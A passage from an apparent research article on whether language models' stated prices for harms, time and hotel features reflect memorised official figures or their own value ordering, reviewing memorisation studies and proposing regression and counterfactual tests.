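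The mixture follows the published order on all three discordant pairs, even though the model's value ordering affects every price between the cheapest and the most expensive. With equal weights (a, b and c all 0.5), the answers would follow the order of the choices instead, at $1,000 for the record, $707 for the back pain and $548 for the novel. So if the dollar answers follow the choices, the model is not simply reciting the listed prices. If they follow the published prices, recall has a strong influence, but the value ordering may have some too, and the researcher needs the full regression to estimate how much.

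In a search through hundreds of goods, some pairs will look discordant only because the scores are noisy, so researchers should confirm each pair with a fresh set of choices. The price question also needs careful wording. If a model takes "what is a pirated novel worth?" to mean "what would a court award?", a legal figure is the right answer. Asking for the most that a public programme should spend to prevent one case would avoid this ambiguity.

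A model might also use recalled prices to make the non-monetary choices, by picking whichever harm has the higher published price. Its scores would then follow the reference prices, leaving few or no discordant pairs, and the test could not distinguish between the hypotheses.

### Further signatures of recall

Recall should affect a model's answers in other ways too. The table lays out a design for checking for these effects, and its last column shows whether anyone has run each check on language models' valuations.

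| Check | Recall predicts | A value ordering predicts | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact published figures | Answers pile up on them | No special preference for them | Design only |
| Figures of a particular year | Answers follow official revisions | Revisions make no difference | Design only |
| No published price | Scattered amounts, or ones borrowed from similar goods | Amounts still follow the ranking | In part, with an unpublished human survey |
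| Changed currency or units | The number stays the same, or a local official figure replaces it | The amount converts | As a robustness check on hotel choices |
| Changed quantity | The figure stays the same, or multiplies exactly | A larger amount of the good gets a higher price | On six models |
| Fictional official price | The real figure persists | The ranking persists | Design only, though a template exists |

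A researcher could look for exact figures by asking the same question several hundred times in different wordings and counting the answers. Round numbers will be common in any case, so the researcher would need to compare the count for a published figure with the counts for nearby ones. If $7.4 million, EPA's figure in 2006 dollars, appears far more often than $7.3 million or $7.5 million, recall is the natural explanation. Finding no such peak is weaker evidence against recall than a peak is for it, because recall is often inexact.

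A researcher could also ask about a project in each year from 2012 to 2025 and check whether the answers follow the US Department of Transportation's value, which rose from $9.1 million to $14.2 million over that period. But a model could come close by adjusting one figure for inflation, so abrupt changes make a better test. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's $26 million for the death of a minor was official guidance only from April 2024 to February 2026. If models trained on text from before the guidance valued preventing a child's death about as highly as preventing an adult's, and models trained on later text valued it twice as highly, the guidance would be a likely cause. But successive models differ in much besides the dates of their training text, so the researcher would also need to compare their answers for goods whose official prices had stayed the same.

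If a good has no published price, the model has no exact figure to repeat. It could still use the price of something similar, since most goods resemble something economists have priced. Researchers can also test familiar goods by comparing the model's answers with human answers that are not yet public. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 choose between life stories that varied in income, length of life and other features, before they published the results of their human survey. The model could not have repeated those results, but it could have drawn on older published prices for a year of life.

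When changing the currency, the researcher should keep the rest of the situation the same. Suppose a model values preventing a death on an American road at $14.2 million. At $1.30 to the pound, it should give about £10.9 million when asked for pounds. An answer of £14.2 million would mean that the model had kept the number and changed only the currency sign, and £2.3 million would suggest that it had switched to the British workplace figure. A correct conversion does little to distinguish recall from a value ordering, because the model could recall $14.2 million and divide. Changing the units is a similar test. A value of $14.2 million per death implies $142 per person for a reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000. Reusens and colleagues change the currency as one of the robustness checks on their hotel prices.

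Economists call the check on quantity a scope test. Alexander and Kling (2026) ran one in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, using a published survey about water quality in American rivers. Six models each advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up at an annual tax of between $20 and $3,000. Alexander and Kling withheld the published name of the water-quality scale so that the models would be less likely to recall the study. They collected 16,200 votes and defined a model's price as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

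The size of the tax barely changed how two of the older models voted. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 votes of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that amount. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave usable prices for some policies, but in five of eight comparisons they valued an improvement to the whole region less than the same improvement to the local watershed alone, which is part of the region. The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope test that Alexander and Kling could score.

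For a household earning $75,000, the amounts from those two models averaged about four and six times the human means. Repetition of the survey's results does not easily explain amounts so far from them. But as Alexander and Kling point out, a model could also pass by applying a learned rule of thumb, such as taking a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance.

A model can also pass a scope test by doing arithmetic. If it has stored the Department of Health and Human Services' figure of $20.27 for an hour of unpaid time, it can multiply that by ten to value a ten-hour wait. An answer of exactly $202.70 would point to a stored rate, particularly since ten hours in one queue may be more than ten times as bad as one hour.

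The last check, modeled on *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), puts the question in an invented country with its own official prices. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks with one rule altered, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. The models usually did better than chance but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions, which suggests that their skill depended partly on the usual conditions. To check that a model had understood the altered rule, the researchers also asked a simpler question, such as which number comes next in base 9.

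In a price version, the prompt might describe a country whose ministry values preventing a death at 300,000 crowns, along with typical wages and rents. The simpler question would ask for the ministry's figure. If the model can state it but still values preventing a death at the equivalent of $14 million, a real-world figure is probably influencing its answer. An answer of 300,000 crowns would show that the model deferred to the ministry or anchored on its figure, not that it recalled a price from training. The researcher could then change the ministry's prices so that they rank two goods in the opposite order from the model's non-monetary ranking. If the model's valuations come from a value ordering, they would tend to preserve the model's ranking, whatever the level of the prices.

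### An orderly ranking on an arbitrary scale

Even if a model recalled its figure of $14.2 million for preventing a death, its other prices might still reflect a value ordering. Experiments with people suggest how prices can take their overall level from an outside number and still rank goods consistently. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases, which gave the students a reason to be truthful.

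The digits had nothing to do with the products, but the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Still, more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one. The economists called this coherent arbitrariness, because the level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them are sensible.

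Some students might have partly remembered the shop prices of familiar products, so the economists' second experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After hearing it, 132 people stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for 40. People asked for more to hear longer noises, with averages of 28, 49 and 66 cents, and the ratios between the amounts for the three lengths were about the same whichever payment they had considered first.

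The third experiment came closest to comparing stated prices with a non-monetary ranking. Ninety people turned three digits of their social security number into a dollar amount, such as $6.78, then said how much they would want to be paid to listen to longer noises. Those with high digits asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low digits asked for $3.55. They then ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste at night. The digits had no detectable effect on that ranking.

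In terms of the regression, an arbitrary number had changed a, the general level of the prices, but not v. A language model could do something similar by taking one price from its training text and spacing its other prices around it according to its value ordering. So if one answer matches an official figure, that is evidence about that answer and the scale, but not about how the model ranks everything else.

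Ariely and colleagues suggest that people remember their first answer and keep later ones consistent with it. This part of the human explanation may not apply to a language model questioned in separate conversations, because the model normally has no earlier answer to refer to. Orderly prices across those conversations need another explanation, such as stored prices or a value ordering. If a researcher asks for all the prices in one conversation, the order of the prices may only show consistency with the first answer.

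People often fail scope tests too. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which willingness to pay to clean one polluted lake in Ontario was statistically indistinguishable from willingness to pay to clean all of the province's polluted lakes. A language model that gives the same price for different quantities may therefore be imitating this human tendency instead of repeating a stored figure. People respond more to quantity when they value several amounts themselves, which is another reason to ask a model about each quantity in a separate conversation.

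The strength of these effects in people is uncertain. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the work with consumer goods at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*. Among 79 students, the correlations between a random number and the lowest acceptable selling price ranged from −0.108 to 0.207, compared with 0.319 to 0.516 in the original experiment. Among other students, who were asked what they would pay, the correlations were all close to zero. The study tested goods and lotteries, not noises, so its results count mainly against the original experiment with goods. Even so, a model that recalls a price level could also have a value ordering.

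An exchange rate between two non-monetary outcomes can also be arbitrary. In the sixth experiment of *Coherent Arbitrariness*, people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink and listening to the noise. Those who had first considered one minute of noise would tolerate up to 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who had first considered three minutes would tolerate 162 seconds. The spacing of a model's scores therefore deserves less trust than their order. Sometimes people don't even have an order. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same economists, reports cases where people who had sampled an experience had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad.

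### Recalling a price and endorsing it

Recalling a price and valuing something at that price may be compatible. A transport official can know the department's $14.2 million figure by heart and also think it is right. People take many of their values from others, so a model's having learned a price from a document does not rule out that the price also guides its choices.

To test this, we can reasonably define endorsing a price as making choices that follow the trade-offs it implies, including when nobody mentions money. The Department of Health and Human Services values preventing a death at $14.1 million and an hour of unpaid time at $20.27, which implies that preventing one death is worth about 696,000 hours. A model that endorsed both prices would prevent the death rather than save 500,000 people an hour each, but would save a million people an hour each rather than prevent the death.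 If it still chose to prevent the death when the alternative was saving ten million people an hour each, its choices would be inconsistent with the two prices, though it might still be able to recite both.

A discordant pair is a more extreme case, in which a model's choices contradict the order of its prices. For example, a model might price a pirated novel at $3,000 and a leaked medical record at $100 but regularly choose to prevent the leak instead of the piracy. It cannot endorse both amounts in this sense, however confidently it states them.

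The objection does hold where the choices fit the published prices, because recall and endorsement then produce the same answers and the regression cannot separate them. The distinction hardly matters for predicting how the model will behave today. It would matter if an agency revised its price and a developer trained the model further on text containing the new one. A model that had only recalled the old price would state the new one but keep choosing as before, while a model whose choices depended on the official price would change both its stated price and its choices.

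## Experiments that probe memorised numbers

Most of the evidence that language models store exact economic figures comes from finance. Share prices and official statistics suit this research because their correct values are on record and new values keep appearing after a model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. The model can't have memorised the later values, so researchers can compare its accuracy on figures from before and after the cutoff.

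### Recall of economic statistics

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, for historical numbers identified by name and date. For example, they might ask for the closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on a particular day. They requested a precise answer and a confidence rating, and the basic version of the prompt included no other information.

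| Figure | Average error, January 1990 to September 2023 | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| Inflation | 0.04 percentage points | 0.38 percentage points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| S&P 500 daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |

The later period contains only 17 monthly figures for unemployment and inflation and six quarterly ones for GDP, but the index results cover 292 days. Recall was also better for recent data. For the monthly change in US jobs, the average error was 66% over the whole period before the cutoff, but it rounded to 0.00% from October 2014 onwards.

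A small error does not always indicate recall. When the prompt included the index's level on the previous two days, GPT-4o's average error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to its 0.50% error before the cutoff. The model could not have memorised the later values, but it could estimate them closely because a stock index rarely moves far in a day. Evidence of memorisation appeared only in the direction of the movements, which the model got right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% after. Similarly, a model given last year's VSL in the prompt could come close to this year's without having memorised it.

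GPT-4o recalled share prices more accurately for larger companies. Between 2014 and the cutoff, its average error was 3.2% for the largest group of companies and 15.2% for the smallest. By analogy, a model is more likely to have memorised a widely quoted value of a statistical life than the cost of a minor injury in a regulatory appendix.

For seven large technology companies, the average error ranged from 0.4% for Meta to 36% for Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues link these differences to the length of the price histories, but stock splits may explain part of them. When a company splits each share into four, data sites often divide its earlier prices by four, so two versions of each earlier price circulate. GPT-4o's errors for Apple were mostly too low, which would be expected if it recalled the divided prices and the researchers compared them with the originals. Meta was the only one of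 the seven that had never split its shares. Official values have the same problem, since a model that recalls EPA's VSL in 2006 dollars will look wrong to a researcher who expects the 2022 version.

### Why instructions and masking failed

Telling a model to ignore official figures may not be enough to get its own valuation. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested a similar instruction by telling GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and then asking for quarterly GDP growth. In one version, the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. GPT-4o still answered 50 of 51 questions about later quarters, with an average error of 0.05 percentage points. This was smaller than its error for quarters up to 2010, which the instruction allowed it to recall.

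Putting the instruction in the user's message had more effect. GPT-4o declined to answer 32 of 50 questions about later quarters, and its average error on the rest was 0.61 percentage points. The later figures may still have influenced those answers, since the model could have recalled them and then imitated a forecaster in 2010. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a researcher cannot infer from such answers what the model would have said without having seen the later data, because every answer is consistent with the model having used that data or not. If a model told to ignore agency values prices a death at $6 million, it may have disregarded those values or started from one and adjusted it.

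Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of company earnings calls, replacing names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders, and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It named the right one for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, for 66% of calls by large companies overall, and for 31% of calls by small ones. It identified the furniture company Ethan Allen from a masked statement that still mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division and design centers. GPT-4o did worse with short texts, identifying 7.5% of the largest companies from a single masked headline, compared with 1.4% for random guessing.

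Masking an official price would be hard because the question reveals the subject. A prompt about the worth of preventing one death points to the literature on the value of a statistical life (VSL) even if it names no agency. A model might also have identified Alexander and Kling's survey from its other details, even without the name of the water-quality scale.

An unsuccessful probe is also weak evidence that a model has not memorised a number, as Calderon and colleagues' results on stored facts suggest. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports this for economic statistics in open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. A simple statistical model fitted to their hidden states, the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a prompt, often estimated the statistics better than the models' written answers did. The advantage was greatest for less common statistics. Some of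 these estimates may combine related facts instead of reproducing a stored figure, but the written answers still understated what the models had learned.

### Misremembered prices

Researchers have to decide how close an answer must be to count as recall. FinLeak-Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about financial markets between January 2022 and June 2023, gives one point for an answer within 1% of the true price and half a point for one within 3%. For example, Nvidia's shares closed at $229.73 on 15 March 2022, so any answer from $227.43 to $232.03 earns full credit. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on it. The models averaged 85% on prices and 93% on questions about how events had affected the market.

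These bands would be too wide to identify the source of a VSL. A band of 1% around the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million runs from about $14.06 million to $14.34 million, which includes the $14.1 million used by the Department of Health and Human Services. Narrower bands would separate the two agencies' figures but miss more answers that a model had recalled imperfectly.

Imperfect recall may influence a model's other answers. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, studied this with questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, about past events and graded each answer as fully right, right with some false details, wrong, or showing no recall. They then matched each forecasting question with the ten most similar past events.

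Forecasts were worst where a model had recalled similar events wrongly. The forecast's squared error was an estimated 0.20 higher when the model recalled all ten outcomes wrongly, and 0.07 higher when it recalled none, than when it recalled the outcomes correctly but with false details. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, and Bhaskara and colleagues point out that gaps in the training text could cause both poor recall and poor forecasts. Still, the result suggests that recalling events wrongly can harm a forecast more than not recalling them at all.

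The study covered events rather than prices, but a misremembered price could affect a valuation in the same way. If a model misremembers the Department of Transportation's VSL as $12.4 million and prices a death at that amount, its answer comes from an official figure. An exact-match test would not count that answer as recall, so such tests undercount recall.

Another test for recall comes from chemistry. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) takes the answers whose first significant digit is correct and measures what share also have the correct second digit. That share should be about 10% if a model is only estimating roughly and near 100% if it is retrieving stored values. Nine models averaged 87%. When the prompt no longer named the chemical property, the share fell only to 83%, apparently because the models inferred the property from the example values in the prompt.

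In a hypothetical version for prices, a researcher asks a model for 50 official figures. The model gets the first digit right for 40 of them, and the second digit is also right for 34 of those 40 (85%), which suggests recall. The researcher would need to calculate the chance level from the list, because official prices are often round and a second digit of zero is easy to guess. The test would also miss some distorted figures, such as the $12.4 million in the earlier example if the true figure were $14.2 million.

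### Testing whether recall affects the answer

A model that can reproduce an official price may not use it in its own valuations. Gao and colleagues developed a test for the equivalent problem in finance, where a model that appears to predict share prices from the news may be reproducing memorised outcomes.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a training cutoff of December 2023, first read 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023. It forecast whether each one would be good (coded as +1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the company's share price.

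Gao and colleagues measured recall with a separate question that gave only the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the next trading day, without the headline. It asked whether the price went up or down, and the model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they could read off the probability of each answer. Their measure of recall, L, is the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down". In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the name and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at 0.9999.

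Next they checked that L reflected real memories. The model's recalled direction helped predict the actual return in the half of the sample with higher L, but not in the half with lower L.

The main test is a regression:

return = β₁ · F + β₂ · L + β₃ · (L × F) + error

Here F is the forecast from the headline, and the full version also adjusts for the company and the date. The interaction term L × F lets the link between forecast and return depend on recall. If the model forecasts only from the headline, β₃ should be zero. Gao and colleagues estimated β₁ at 0.141 and β₃ at 0.162. Compared with a neutral headline, a good one was therefore associated with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when L was 0 and 0.30 points higher when L was 1. They found a weaker interaction of the same kind when the model predicted companies' investment from earnings calls.

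Finally, they repeated the analysis on headlines from 2024, after the cutoff. The forecasts still predicted returns, but the interaction was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This null result is weak evidence, because L was below 0.0001 for every 2024 headline and a sample with so little variation in L could hardly have revealed an interaction. The drop in L is better evidence, since it shows that L depends on what the model saw in training.

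The positive interaction could also arise without memorisation. Gao and colleagues' proof assumes that the unpredictable part of returns is equally large at all levels of L. But L was highest in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far. On days when all price changes are larger, the gap in returns between good and bad headlines will tend to be larger too.

### A version of the test for valuations

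Valuations have no later outcome to compare with, but a researcher could test whether a model's prices follow published prices more closely when the model recalls them. This adds two terms to the regression in the previous section:

log P = a + b · log R + c · v + d · L + k · (L × log R) + error

P is again the price the model states, R is the published price, and v is the good's score from non-monetary choices. L now measures how readily the model recalls the published price. The weight on log R is b for a good whose published price the model doesn't recall and b + k for one it always recalls. If b were 0.3 and k were 0.6, a 10% higher published price would go with a stated price about 3% higher in the first case and 9% higher in the second.

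The procedure would have five steps:

1. Ask for each valuation without mentioning an agency, law or settlement.
2. In separate conversations, ask for the published figure and allow "unknown" as an answer. An amount of money spans several words or symbols, so its probability is harder to read off than that of "up". The researcher could instead ask 100 times and set L to the share of replies that give a figure.
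3. Check that the recalled figures are more accurate when L is high.
4. Fit the regression and see whether k is positive.
5. Repeat the test with prices published after the model's training cutoff.

A model can recall a wrong price with high confidence, so the researcher should run the fourth step twice, once with the true published price as R and once with the price the model recalled. If the recalled prices predict the valuations better than the true ones, that would be good evidence that wrongly recalled prices affect the valuations.

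The last step is harder than in finance because a model could predict most new official prices by adjusting the old ones for inflation. An abrupt change, such as the $26 million value for children, would again be a better test, provided the model was trained before April 2024.

The researcher would also have to turn off web search. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour. Three separate tests found no evidence that the models were copying published forecasts before each official release. After the release, their estimates quickly moved to the official number. A model with web access could likewise match a new VSL without having memorised anything.

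Even a positive k could have more than one explanation. The prices that models recall best are probably those of well-known harms, and a model may have learned enough about those harms to value them much as people do. Its valuations would then be closer to the published prices even without recall. Sample size is another difficulty. A list of official prices might have a few dozen entries, while Gao and colleagues had more than 90,000 observations. Asking about each good in many wordings would reduce the noise but not increase the number of goods.

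### Tests with altered conditions

Researchers can also change the facts in a prompt and see whether the answer changes. This approach follows Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Reciting?*, whose altered tasks included chess with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped.

Li and colleagues tested five trading systems built on GPT-4o. They removed or rewrote company news, replaced past prices with averages or random movements, and changed financial ratios. Between 69% and 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the systems were mostly reciting memorised patterns. Recall is a plausible explanation, because the questions concerned ten famous companies in 2022 and 2023. But a system that recommends buying in almost every situation would also give unchanged predictions, and some of the alterations may not have justified a different prediction.

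The test with an invented ministry's prices would be similarly ambiguous. A model that ignores the ministry's figure may be recalling a real price or may have a stable valuation of its own.

### Tracing an answer to training text

For a few models, researchers can search the training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text used to train its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace finds stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in that text and shows the documents that contain them. Most leading companies keep their training text private, so outsiders cannot do this for their models.

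A match shows that the model could have learned the words from those documents, but not that it did. A match on a common number is weak evidence, because "$10 million" also appears in articles about film budgets, house sales and lottery prizes. Xiong and colleagues describe a stricter concept, k-eidetic memorisation, which applies only to reproduced text that appears in at most k training examples. The British figure of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury might qualify with a fairly small k, but "$10 million" would not. A researcher could make a match more informative by searching for documents that mention both the number and the subject, such as "$7.4 million" near "statistical life".

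Finding no match would not rule out recall either. The figure might appear in the training text as "7.4 million dollars", or the model might have adjusted a memorised figure for inflation.

A model can also combine stored numbers in new ways. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate rows for well-known data tables. For a table of California housing, GPT-3.5's rows shared on average only 3.1 of 10 values with the closest real row, yet every value appeared somewhere in the table. A tracing tool would find each number but no source for the whole row. Similarly, if a model assigned a real agency's figure to the wrong harm, the tool would find the figure but no source linking it to that harm.

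The most convincing evidence would come from training two models on the same text, except that one model's text leaves out every document containing a given price. If only the model trained on those documents gave that price, the documents would be the likely cause. Training two large models this way is expensive, but researchers could run the experiment with small models and an invented price.

### Direct tests against official prices

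No published study appears to compare official figures for the value of preventing a death with the values language models give when asked. There may be no such study for injuries or privacy breaches either.

In the nearest equivalent, *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models what economic cost a ton of carbon dioxide imposes on society and how much emitting it should cost. They compared the answers with an estimate of €300 in climate damage per ton from the German Environment Agency, where two of them work. Most of the models' answers were between €50 and €200.

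The models evidently did not all repeat the agency's figure, but they may have repeated others. Eleven of them gave answers of up to €100, roughly in line with the price of emission permits in the European Union, which averaged €73.43 at auction in 2025. Companies pay the permit price to emit a ton, and it depends partly on how many permits governments issue, so it does not measure the damage. A model that gave it as the economic cost would be repeating a real price, but not an estimate of the damage. Kunkel and colleagues were studying environmental attitudes and did not test which published figures each model could recall, so their results can't show whether this happened.

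The two questions produced different amounts. Most models put the economic cost at or above what they thought emitting a ton should cost. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that "should" brings in other considerations, such as the burden a high carbon price places on society. A model that gave different amounts was not simply repeating one recalled figure, but it could still have started from a published figure and reduced it, or recalled a damage estimate for one question and a permit price for the other.

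## Prices inferred from choices, compared with published figures

Four studies have used language models' choices to infer prices for hotel room features, waiting, walking, hunger, pain and travel time. Some of these prices can be compared with published figures. None of the studies was designed to test for recall, and none asked the models whether they could state the published figures.

### Hotel rooms

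Reusens and colleagues took the room features and prices for their 240 choices from a survey, published in 2015, of guests at a medium-sized Hong Kong hotel. Six features and five prices between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night make 480 possible rooms, which they paired at random. In each prompt, they told the model that a user relied on it for all decisions and asked it to answer only "A" or "B".

The usable results came from three models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers left out four smaller models because their choices often depended on which room came first, or implied that a higher price made a room more attractive. The table shows the inferred prices in Hong Kong dollars.

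| Feature | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Each higher floor | 22 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Club access | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Wine and beer in the free mini-bar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 128 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |

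The models did not reproduce the survey's estimates. Gemini's prices for the mini-bar and the smartphone were within 30% of the survey's, but its price for club access was almost twice the guests' price, and Llama's was more than four times as high.

The order of the prices is stronger evidence than their size. Guests valued the harbour view far more than a refundable booking, while all three models valued the refundable booking more. A model could have learned the guests' order without the survey's tables, because Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation*, a hotel trade article, advises hotels to charge more for a harbour view and less for free cancellation. Even if the models had stored that advice, their valuations did not match it.

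The models could still have used other prices memorized from their training text. Hotels advertise surcharges for club floors and flexible bookings, which probably appear in far more documents than one survey does. Reusens and colleagues did not compare the models' prices with these surcharges.

Llama's estimated price for club access, HK$1,874, should also be treated with caution. It exceeds the HK$1,600 difference between the cheapest and most expensive rooms, so no pair of rooms could test it directly. The estimate shows that club access affected Llama's choices more than the full range of room prices did, but not how much more.

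### How stable the hotel prices were

Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in each pair and repeated the experiment. Llama's price for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365, while Gemini's barely changed. Part of the gap between these models and the guests is therefore noise. The prices for club access and refundable bookings stayed high after the swap in all three models.

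Descriptions had a large effect on the inferred prices. The standard prompt mentioned that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Removing those words roughly halved the average price of club access in every model. Adding a passage about sunsets over the water and famous people's boats to the description of the harbour view almost doubled the view's price for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

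If a model had memorised a single price for club access, its valuation should not depend on whether the prompt lists what the club offers. But a model could also have memorised prices for a hotel breakfast and a cocktail and added them up, and then a shorter list would give a lower total. The result is therefore stronger evidence against one memorised figure per feature than against a sum of several.

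In another version, the researchers converted all the prices to US dollars, so rooms cost between $208 and $416. If the models had used a stored number regardless of its currency, the inferred prices would have been nearly eight times as high when converted back to Hong Kong dollars. Most stayed similar, although GPT-4o's price for club access rose and one run of Llama gave higher floors a negative value. This result, like any correct conversion, is compatible with both recall and a value ordering.

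Gemini's prices stayed fairly stable and Llama's varied most across three rewordings of the room descriptions, a new set of pairs and a more random output setting. Adjusting the survey for inflation does not help explain the gaps, because it raises the guests' price for the view to HK$909, further from all three models' prices.

Information about the user changed the prices far more than any of these checks did. One version described a business traveller whose company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The inferred price of club access was then HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. These prices are implausibly high for breakfast and cocktails, and probably reflect a price coefficient close to zero.

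Another version described a student travelling as cheaply as possible. Gemini then chose the cheaper room every time, so the researchers could not infer any prices from its choices. GPT-4o's price for club access fell to HK$160, and Llama's became negative.

The Hong Kong survey reported a price for club access of HK$513 among business travellers and HK$411 among leisure travellers. A model that repeated the survey would have changed its price by about a quarter between the two, but GPT-4o's price changed by a factor of 80. The descriptions of the travellers practically specified how much weight to give money, so a larger change than the survey's was reasonable, but a change this large shows that these prices depended little on any fixed figure. Adding three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room also raised the price of club access, to between 6 and 10 times its level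 without them.

### Official prices for an hour

Time is a better subject for a test of recall than hotel rooms, because governments publish official prices for it, which they use to decide whether a new road or railway is worth building. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) sets out the US method. For personal trips, the department divides the median household's annual income by 2,080, the number of hours in a year of 40-hour weeks, and takes a fixed percentage of the result. For business trips, it uses the median wage plus taxes and benefits.

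The current U.S. federal price of an hour of local personal travel is $21.80. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides from the U.S. Department of Transportation, applies it to a railway crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes for trains. With an average of 1.52 people per car, a bridge would save time worth $403,155 a year. A table from Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the other federal prices as $28.20 for personal trips between cities and $37.20 for business trips. It also notes that the federal guidance doubles the price for waiting. California uses $16.45 for personal travel, in 2021 dollars. Britain estimated its official values in a national study, according to the Department for Transport's *Value of travel time and value of travel time reliability scoping study*.

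A model could therefore produce an official price either by recalling $21.80 or by recalling a typical income and the usual method and then calculating the price. Both would give similar answers for an average American, but only the calculation would give different prices for people with different incomes.

### Waiting, walking, hunger and pain

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Communications of the ACM*) studied how much money it takes for a model to accept an inconvenience on a user's behalf. One prompt said that the user had arrived for an appointment and could earn a certain amount by waiting 60 minutes in a room with snacks and a bathroom. The researchers varied the amount from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, asked about each amount five times, and fitted a logistic curve to the yes and no answers. The price of the inconvenience, a measure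 of willingness to accept, is the amount at which the curve reaches a 50% chance of acceptance.

The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results describe systems that developers have since replaced.

| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Waiting 60 minutes for food | Electric shock at half of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
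| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | Under €0.10 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

The highest price for an hour of waiting was 55 times the lowest. If all six models had used the same official price, their answers would have been close together. The US rate for waiting would have put them around $44, but every model's answer was far below that. The official price may not suit this scenario, though, because the user had nothing else to do that day and had a comfortable place to sit.

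The tasks in the first three columns each take about an hour, so a model that applied one stored hourly rate would give them similar prices. For every model, the highest of the three prices was at least three times the lowest. Tiredness and hunger could justify a difference, but a model that accounted for them would be using more than a stored hourly rate.

Llama's €0.96 may simply reflect how the prompts wrote each amount. They gave euros and cents separately, so an offer of €0.93 appeared as 0 euros and 93 cents. A model that refused offers of zero euros and accepted anything from one euro upwards would get a price very close to €0.96. Llama had the same price whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, and accepted about €1 for waits of up to five hours. This looks more like a reaction to the format than a recalled or considered price.

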